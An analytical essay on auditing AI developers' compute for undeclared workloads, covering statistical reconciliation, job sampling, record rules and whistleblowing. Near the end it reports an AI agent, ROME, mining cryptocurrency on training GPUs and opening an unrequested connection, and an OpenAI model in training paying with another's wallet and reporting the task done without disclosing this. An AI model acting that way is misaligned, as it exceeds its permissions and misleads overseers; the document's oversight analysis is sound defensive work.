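The longer the auditor waits, the smaller the steady diversion she can detect, but the diverted compute adds up in the meantime. A workload she could just detect after a year would have performed over 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. However long she waits, the persistent error prevents her from reliably detecting a diversion below 3.3% of capacity.

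An insider who works slowly is therefore harder to detect. If he uses 7.2 million GPU-hours in a single month, the monthly check has about a 94% chance of flagging him, but the annual check has only about a 16% chance if he spreads the same amount over a year. The IAEA plans for both approaches, which it calls abrupt and protracted diversion. An AI model trained slowly, however, may be out of date by the time it is ready.

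More data won't remove a persistent error, so somebody has to find the cause, which can be expensive. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment and collected in its cracks and corners. Lyman reports that MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, so even if all the missing plutonium was stuck in the machinery, the IAEA couldn't be 95% confident that a significant quantity hadn't been lost. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing and cleaning out the old equipment and installing replacements, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

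Reconciling more often makes it easier to detect an insider who uses a lot of compute in a short time. If the example developer reconciled every day with an s of 3%, the detectable size would be about 237,000 GPU-hours in one day. An insider who took the whole fleet for about seven hours would use 720,000 GPU-hours, which is 30% of that day's capacity but only 1% of the month's, so the daily check would easily catch it. However, daily figures would probably have a larger s, since a late entry matters more when the period is short. Daily reconciliation alone also wouldn't help detect 1,000 chips that run all month, because they use only 1% of capacity each day.

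Frequent balances are more practical for chips than for plutonium. According to Lyman, a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so weekly stocktakings are impractical. Plants can instead estimate the material inside the equipment while it runs, a method called near-real-time accountancy. The operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, helped write a 2001 paper that described its system of this kind as fully operational. Thorp later leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting department found the first sign of the leak before any safety instrument detected it, but frequent checks are of little use unless someone acts on them promptly.

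### Dividing the fleet

The auditor can also balance each cluster separately, which makes a concentrated workload a larger share of the total she is checking. If the example fleet consists of ten clusters of 10,000 chips, each with an s of 3% of its own capacity, the detectable size for one cluster is 9.9% of 10,000 chips, or about 990.

If the auditor checks ten clusters, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a month with no undeclared workload. To bring this back to 5% overall, the auditor has to raise each cluster's alarm line until its false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. This raises the detectable size to 4.2 s, or about 1,260 chips.

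| Check | Detectable size, chips for the month |
|---|---|
| One cluster, with a higher alarm line to allow for ten checks | 1,260 |
| Whole fleet, if the clusters' errors are independent | 3,100 |
| Whole fleet, if every cluster has the same error | 9,900 |

An insider who knows about the separate checks might run 300 chips in each cluster, well below the size that any single cluster's check can detect. But if the clusters' errors are independent, they partly cancel in the fleet's total, leaving an s of about 0.95%. A check on that total would detect the 3,000 chips about 94% of the time, so the auditor should keep both checks. If every cluster has the same error, perhaps because they all use the same faulty software, the errors don't cancel and both checks would probably miss the 3,000 chips.

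If the auditor divided the fleet further, into a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips, and s stayed the same, the detectable size in one cluster would be only about 150 chips. But s would probably rise, because one broken rack matters more in a small cluster. Shared pools add another problem when jobs move between clusters. If the log credits a month of work on 500 chips to the wrong cluster, the fleet's total is still right, but the totals for two clusters of 10,000 chips are each off by 5%. The IAEA has a sensible rule that the size of a plant's accounting area should depend on how accurately inspectors can balance it. For a developer, this suggests drawing boundaries that jobs seldom cross.

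### Why larger fleets are harder to check

A given s represents more compute in a larger fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet at the end of three successive years. The table applies the example's assumptions to those estimates, with an MFU of 40% and a 30-day month.

| End of year | OpenAI's fleet, million H100-equivalents | 1% of a month, FLOP | Detectable size if s = 1%, FLOP |
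|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.10 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 1.74 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |

By the end of 2025, 1% of a month's compute on OpenAI's fleet was nearly enough to train GPT-4. At an s of 1%, an undeclared workload would have needed almost three times GPT-4's estimated training compute to stand out. At an s of 3%, it would have needed about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. OpenAI's actual s could be lower or higher than any of these figures.

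Epoch AI's 90% interval for the 2025 fleet runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so 1% of a month could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed with 8-bit numbers, but these calculations use its 16-bit speed, which is half as high. A run that used 8-bit numbers throughout could perform up to twice as many operations in the same time.

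For a fleet of a million H100s, the example board's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 0.1% of a month's compute, the same proportion as one significant quantity in a year of Rokkasho's plutonium. For OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, it was 0.06%. To detect such a run reliably, an auditor would have needed an s of 0.017%, or about 300 chips out of 1.74 million.

A larger fleet should have a smaller percentage error to the extent that its errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in those two years. If all its errors had been independent, the smallest detectable workload, in FLOP, would have grown only about fourfold. But mistakes in shared software or in the definition of an outage affect the whole fleet and grow with it. The IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants is a flat percentage for a similar reason, as it doesn't assume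 that large plants are more accurate.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's fourfold annual growth roughly matches the four- to fivefold annual growth in compute for the largest training runs, so a secret model of the detectable size might be no closer to the best models than it was in 2023. But if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, a model that had that ability in 2023 would still have it.

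Growth may slow, since no developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips indefinitely. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even at that rate, the detectable size would increase more than sixfold in two years if s stayed the same.

### Can the auditor learn what is normal?

All of these figures depend on s, and a developer might object that the auditor could make s small by studying past months. If honest months always have a high rate of cancelled jobs, for example, she can expect that rate and look only for departures from it. The IAEA similarly estimates the errors at each nuclear facility from past measurements, often by comparing the operator's figures with the inspectors' own over many inspections.

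This objection is a good one where errors come mainly from machines and bookkeeping. Chips break at a fairly steady rate, and a scheduler that loses 0.5% of its entries in March will probably lose about as many in April. But with only twelve months of data, the auditor is unsure of both the average and the standard deviation, so she has to raise her alarm line from 1.645 to about 1.87 standard deviations. With four quarterly figures, she has to raise it to about 2.6.

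AI developers change quickly, so a baseline built from older data may be a poor guide to later months. A fleet that quadruples in a year grows by about 12% a month, and many of the new chips are of a different generation. The work also changes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and running models for users, whereas research and development had taken the larger share in 2024. A whole data centre can also change hands, as xAI's Colossus 1 did.

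Research is the least predictable part. In the example month, it uses about 37 million logged GPU-hours. Suppose cancelled jobs take 60% of that on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, which would be quite steady for work that depends on the results of experiments. Then s is 1.85 million GPU-hours and the detectable size is 6.1 million, or about 8,500 chips for the month. This check would not catch an insider who disguised 445,000 GPU-hours as cancelled experiments.

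The auditor can reasonably adjust her baseline for changes she knows about, such as a pause in training or the arrival of new chips, but the explanations usually come from the organisation she is checking. This problem arose at another plant in Tokaimura, which reprocesses used fuel. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected, as Dawn reported. A few months later, according to Lyman, Japan reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. All three explanations are physically plausible, but Lyman questioned how anyone could know such precise amounts, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

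Using a learned baseline also means assuming that there were no undeclared workloads while the baseline data was collected. If an insider was already using 1,000 unlogged chips when the auditor began to collect data, those 720,000 GPU-hours a month are included in the average that the auditor subtracts. The residual would change only when the insider stopped, and a one-sided test for increases would not flag the drop.

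## What would make smaller workloads visible, and at what cost?

When an auditor compares totals, one workload is hard to distinguish from errors in the figures for the whole fleet. She can avoid much of this difficulty by examining individual jobs. She won't have time to examine them all, but one of the methods financial auditors use to choose which invoices to read also works well for compute.

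### Drawing GPU-hours at random

Monetary-unit sampling treats every dollar in the accounts as a separate item. The auditor imagines the dollars on all of a company's invoices laid end to end, picks a random starting point and takes, say, every 300,000th dollar. She examines each invoice that contains a selected dollar. An invoice for $500,000 is certain to be examined, whereas an invoice for $1,000 has one chance in 300. More of the effort therefore goes to large items, which *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling*, the AUASB's Australian edition of the international rules, describes as an advantage of the method.

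The sample also gives an estimate of the total error. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of US government bodies, has an example with the same interval of $300,000. The auditor finds a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item and a $100 error in a $1,000 item. She counts the first error as $50,000 because she examines every item that large. The small item is 10% wrong and represents $300,000 of similar items, so she counts its error as $30,000. Her estimate of the total error is $80,000.

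A compute auditor can draw GPU-hours instead of dollars. She picks hours at random from the 61.2 million in the example month's log and examines the jobs they belong to. That might mean reading the approval, the code and the list of training data, then asking the researcher what came of the job. Suppose that a fraction f of the logged hours carries a false purpose, and that an examination recognises a false purpose with probability q. Each draw then has a probability of f × q of exposing one, and the chance that n draws expose at least one is

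1 − (1 − f × q)ⁿ.

| Share of logged hours with a false purpose | GPU-hours | Draws for a 95% chance if q = 1 | Draws for a 95% chance if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 612,000 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 61,200 | 2,995 | 5,990 |

This is a great improvement on fleet totals. Even with an s of 1%, those could reliably reveal only workloads of 2.4 million GPU-hours or more, and they couldn't reveal a falsely described job at all. But very small jobs are still impractical to detect. The auditor would need more than 430,000 draws to have a 95% chance of selecting the 420-GPU-hour fine-tuning job.

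Fleet size doesn't affect the number of draws if f stays the same. But if the board cares about a fixed number of GPU-hours, f shrinks as the fleet grows. On a fleet ten times as large, 612,000 GPU-hours would be 0.1% of the log, and the auditor would need 2,995 draws instead of 299. AUASB describes the same effect for amounts of money, where a larger population needs a larger sample unless materiality rises in proportion.

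### What an examination can miss

Nobody knows q, the chance that an examiner who looks at a job will recognise its false purpose. Auditors use the term "non-sampling risk" for the risk of examining an item and missing what is wrong with it, and a larger sample doesn't necessarily reduce it. The formula assumes that every draw gives a fresh chance of recognising the false purpose, which is roughly true if the insider spreads his work over hundreds of separate jobs. If he puts it all into one large job, 598 draws will almost certainly select that job, probably several times. But an examiner who believes the paperwork the first time will probably believe it again, so at a q of 0.5 the chance of catching him stays near 50% however many draws she makes. She would do better to examine the large jobs more thoroughly.

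The developer could estimate q by planting test jobs with false purposes and counting how many the examiners recognise. If they recognise 10 out of 20, the best estimate is 0.5, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.73. For an f of 1%, the auditor would then need between about 410 and 1,100 draws. The estimate may also be too high, because whoever writes the test jobs has less at stake than a real insider and may disguise them less carefully.

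Suppose each examination takes an auditor four hours and a researcher one. Then 299 examinations a month would take about 1,200 hours of auditors' time, or seven or eight full-time staff, and about 300 hours of researchers' time. At 2,995 examinations a month, the developer would need about 75 auditors. The actual number of auditors would be lower because several draws often fall in the same large job.

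The auditor could save effort by sampling only research, which accounts for about 37 million of the logged hours. The undeclared workload of 720,000 GPU-hours would be almost 2% of the research hours, and about 150 draws would be enough if q were 1. But AUASB warns that results for one part of a population apply only to that part, and this sample would miss a job that an insider had filed under customer service.

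### Hours with no job in the log

Sampling the log can't find work that is missing from it. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded sales, and they solve it by starting from a different record. In an example from GAO, the auditor picks shipments at random from a shipping log and checks whether the company billed for them in the right period.

For compute, she could start from the list of chips, pick a random chip and an hour for which it has no logged job, and check whether the chip was idle. In the example month, 10.8 million of the 72 million GPU-hours have no logged job. If the whole unexplained residual of 720,000 GPU-hours came from an unlogged workload, that workload would take up 6.7% of those hours, and 44 random draws would have a 95% chance of landing on it at least once.

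This seems to take very little effort, but it requires trustworthy power readings for each chip, or at least each server, for the whole month. It also covers only chips on the list. Some of the chips she finds running will be running for legitimate reasons, such as an engineer testing a repaired machine without going through the scheduler.

### Better records and tighter limits

The developer can also change how researchers get and use compute, so that false entries are harder to make and easier to recognise. These changes burden researchers more than sampling does, because they also affect those whose jobs the auditor never samples.

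**Requiring a purpose and a named approver for every large job** would expose unapproved work, since the scheduler could refuse to start it. Someone could still lie, but they would have to put a specific lie on record, and the auditor would know whom to ask. The entry should name the model the job starts from, the data it uses and where it saves its results, because a program can compare these details with what the job does. It can't do that with a phrase like "exploratory research". The approver should also come from outside the team, so that an insider would need an accomplice.

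The rule could cover most of the compute while exempting most jobs. On SAKURAONE, the Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs, the largest 3.3% of jobs took 73.3% of GPU time. If the example developer ran 100,000 jobs a month with the same distribution, 3,300 would need an entry. At ten minutes each for the researcher and the approver, the entries would take 1,100 hours of work a month. Waiting for an approver who is asleep or on holiday could easily be a greater burden than the paperwork, so the developer would need somebody on call.

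The smaller jobs would still account for 16.3 million GPU-hours, and an insider could split a large job into pieces that each stay under the limit. The rule should therefore also apply when a person's small jobs together exceed a set total.

**A ceiling on unassigned exploratory compute** could set that amount. Suppose the developer divides its 12 million GPU-hours of research slack equally among 600 researchers. Each gets 20,000 GPU-hours a month, or about 28 chips running continuously, to use without giving a reason. An insider who wanted 720,000 GPU-hours in a month would need the allowances of 36 people. One person's allowance for a year would total 240,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at an MFU of 40%. That is less than a third of the example board's threshold, but it would cover hundreds of fine-tuning jobs.

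This is probably the measure researchers would resent most. A researcher whose idea works on 28 chips has to stop and apply for more just when she most wants to continue. If approval is slow, she may drop the idea or learn to write whatever purpose gets approved fastest. Purposes written that way would make the records less truthful, and the auditor would find it harder to tell harmless exaggeration from a secret project. The developer could reduce the temptation by accepting honest but uncertain purposes, such as "repeat last week's test on a model ten times as large", and by letting a job start while the approver considers the request.

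**Balancing each pool separately** makes unlogged work easier to spot, because the work is a larger share of one pool than of the whole fleet. Forbidding teams to borrow from each other would keep the accounts separate, but it could waste far more compute than an insider would take. In the pool of 20,000 chips that three teams share, Team A borrows 3,000 chips on average. If those chips stood idle instead, the developer would lose 2.16 million GPU-hours a month, three times what the undeclared workload uses.

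It would be better to allow borrowing and record every loan in both the borrower's and the lender's accounts. Different people would then keep separate records of the same hours, as a buyer and seller do for a sale on credit. Team B's manager would have a reason to object if the log showed her lending chips to a job she had never heard of. The cost is mostly in software, but frequent preemption would create many small loans to record.

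**A review of large cancelled jobs** addresses work that an insider describes as a failed experiment. If cancelled jobs use 36.7 million GPU-hours, as the Shanghai figures would imply, at most 734 of them can have used 50,000 or more each. The developer could require teams to keep the last checkpoint of every such job for 30 days so that a reviewer can test the model. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. At that price, storage for all 734 checkpoints would cost about $330,000, assuming 10 terabytes each. This is affordable compared with the example fleet's time, which is worth $144 million a month at $2 per GPU-hour. Reviewing 734 jobs would be harder. An insider who knew the limit could also divide his 720,000 GPU-hours into 15 jobs just below it, so the auditor should sample some smaller cancelled jobs too.

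**Matching the developer's list of chips against cloud invoices** takes researchers almost no time, because finance staff can do it. It can reveal rented chips missing from the list and unauthorised use of chips that the developer pays for by the hour.

### How unauthorised computing has come to light

Documented cases give some idea of which measures work in practice. But most of these cases involve people who wanted money, so they may be a poor guide to someone who wants to train a secret model.

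NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014), from the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation, describes a researcher who mined bitcoin on supercomputers the foundation had funded. Mining means performing a huge number of calculations in return for newly created cryptocurrency. He used over $150,000 worth of computing at two universities to produce bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. He said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both universities reported that he may have tried to conceal his activity, for instance by reaching one machine through a mirror site in Europe. The inspector general learned of the case through reports about the researcher, but doesn't describe what first aroused suspicion. The foundation suspended him government-wide, and he lost access to all the supercomputers it funded.

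CryptoPotato's *Cryptojacking Scandal* reports another mining case, in which Joshua Armbrust left the American company Digital River in February 2020 and kept using its Amazon cloud account for more than a year. He ran his programs between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m., earning $5,895 and costing the company $45,270. Company reviewers noticed unusual fees and traced the activity to his internet address.

Thieves who hurry run up much larger bills. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who steal companies' access to AI models and resell it. One made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Others were more careful. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts, and one intruder created a hidden account disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills.

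*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an AI agent that can write and run programs, used some of the GPUs provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to. It also opened a connection, again unasked, through which an outside computer could reach in. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* links the researchers behind ROME to an AI laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining, along with attempts to reach the internal network. The researchers first suspected a badly configured system or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular times, they compared them with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code.

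The table converts the costs at $2 per GPU-hour. The comparison is rough because the mining used different hardware and the price of AI calls includes the seller's profit.

| Case | Cost | GPU-hours at $2 | Share of the example month | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining on research supercomputers | Over $150,000 | Over 75,000 | 0.1% | Reports to the inspector general |
| Mining on Digital River's account | $45,270 | About 23,000 | 0.03% | Unusual cloud fees |
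| Stolen AI access, largest case | Nearly $1 million | Under 500,000 | Under 0.7% | Not reported |
| Mining by ROME | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Firewall alerts |

A monthly check of the example fleet's total would probably have missed each of the first three, since even the largest is only about a fifth of 2.4 million GPU-hours, the smallest amount the check could reliably detect. A daily check might have caught the stolen access because it was so concentrated. Sampling the log would take about 2,400 draws to have a 95% chance of finding 75,000 GPU-hours, even if every examination succeeded.

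The compute log would not have exposed ROME's mining, however many GPU hours it used, because every hour would have been recorded under a legitimate training job. Recording a purpose and a named approver wouldn't have helped either, because the researchers would have described the job truthfully. Outbound network traffic revealed the mining, but a secret training run might not need any.

A more recent incident at OpenAI also shows the value of examining what a job does. According to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, a model in training paid for a task on 26 June 2026 with test currency from somebody else's wallet and reported the work as done without mentioning where the money came from. The currency had no market value, and the compute involved was presumably trivial. OpenAI found out on 25 September, after expanding its internal monitoring. An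 auditor may learn only months later what she should have looked for, so the developer should keep detailed records for longer than one reconciliation period.

All of these people and systems were caught. Those who took more care, or took less compute, may not appear in any report.

### Responding to an ambiguous discrepancy

Most discrepancies an auditor finds will have more than one plausible explanation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses for inspectors of international agreements, and the milder ones suit a single developer well.

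The inspector begins by asking for clarification. Suppose the example developer's unexplained residual is 1.5 million GPU-hours higher than usual. The developer replies that 2,000 new chips were on its list from the first of the month, but that engineers didn't switch them on until the sixteenth. That accounts for

2,000 chips × 15 days × 24 hours = 720,000 GPU-hours.

The auditor should ask for evidence from outside the developer, such as the installer's records, because a false explanation of the same kind would account for exactly the compute an undeclared workload used.

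If 780,000 GPU-hours remain unexplained, the auditor can focus on the facility, activity or staff in question. Baker and colleagues suggest applying the ordinary checks more intensively there, for example by sampling more jobs. AUASB similarly advises auditors to look for a feature that the suspicious items share, and then examine everything else that has it. If several doubtful jobs ran only at night, as Armbrust's did, the auditor could examine all the night jobs from the same accounts. The expense of these extra checks also gives the developer a reason to keep better records.

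If this fails, Baker and colleagues would let more people see more of the evidence, starting with the developer's own relevant employees and perhaps ending with inspectors who read the code. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that some or all of the chips be switched off while they investigate. If 10,000 chips were switched off for three days, the example developer would lose 720,000 GPU-hours, as much as the workload the auditor was looking for would use. The auditor would need strong evidence or a very serious suspicion to justify that.

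Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a party from many small violations that are each too unclear to punish. Such penalties may make sense between states, but inside a company they would punish some honest researchers for untidy records. Those researchers might respond by avoiding any experiment that was hard to explain.

### False alarms and secrets

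Examining more jobs also produces more false suspicions, which researchers must spend time clearing up. If examiners wrongly doubt 2% of honest jobs, then in a month with no undeclared work, 299 examinations would produce about six false suspicions, and 2,995 would produce about 60. If each takes a researcher two days to clear up, the larger sample would take up about 120 working days a month, in addition to the examinations themselves. The auditor can reduce resentment by making clear that she chooses jobs at random and by treating requests for clarification as routine.

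To judge whether a job matches its stated purpose, examiners may also have to read unpublished methods that would be valuable to competitors. The developer's own audit staff could do most of this work, but they are less independent than outside examiners. Outsiders could read the material on the developer's premises without taking copies. They might at first report only whether each job matched its approval, then give details of any that were doubtful.

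### When a senior executive controls the records

These steps assume that the developer wants the truth. If the chief executive ordered the secret work, he may be able to choose who answers the auditor's questions, limit what she sees or dismiss her.

Financial auditing has a partial remedy. GAO requires managers to agree, before an audit of their organisation's internal controls over financial reporting, to give the auditor all the relevant information they know of, anything else she requests, and unrestricted access to staff. If restrictions keep her from doing the necessary work and she can't reach an opinion, she must tell management and those who oversee it, such as a board, in writing.

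A compute auditor should have the same right, and the independent directors should appoint and dismiss her. If she refused to give an opinion, the directors would know that nobody had ruled out a secret project, though her refusal wouldn't prove that one existed. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. A regulator could write a similar rule for developers.

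A daily copy of the scheduler's log would also help if it went to someone the executive can't command, such as an outside firm working for the independent directors. The log is small compared with the models, so copying it costs little. The executive could still have his staff enter a false purpose for a job from the start, but he couldn't remove the job from the outside copy after somebody asked about it. If he controls the board as well, only a regulator or a court with legal powers to enter the data centre could insist on an investigation.

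### Whistleblowers

An employee can report a secret job of 84 GPU-hours as easily as one of 14 million. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared use of a known cluster: the researchers and engineers who do the work, the managers who order it, the staff who run the cluster, and anyone who helps deceive the monitors. Engineers on a legitimate project may also notice that someone has altered it to hide something else.

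The chance that somebody reports a project depends on how many people know about it. If k people know and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5%, that chance is 64% when 20 people know but only 14% when three do. Both figures may be too high, because an insider would choose accomplices he trusted. Large projects usually need more people, so size indirectly affects the chance of a report.

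The developer or a regulator can try to raise p. Baker and colleagues point to the SEC, which reported awarding whistleblowers $600 million in 2023. Awards are 10% to 30% of the fines that the whistleblowers' information helped to secure. Because rewards may also attract false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the claim. They also propose that many employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, and that every visit last equally long, so that the visits don't reveal who is a whistleblower.

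Employees can help check a developer's claims without knowing that anything is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the claims about their own work and asking whether those claims are true. A researcher might read that her team used 720,000 GPU-hours on data quality in June and remember that it used about half that. She would see only claims about work she already knew, so the check would reveal few new secrets.

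None of this helps if nobody else knows about the workload. One person who fine-tunes a model alone has no accomplice who could report him. In the scenario that Forethought describes, the chief executive has replaced his staff with obedient AI systems, so there may be no employees left to notice. The researchers training ROME learned of its mining only from the firewall alerts, so they could not have reported it earlier.
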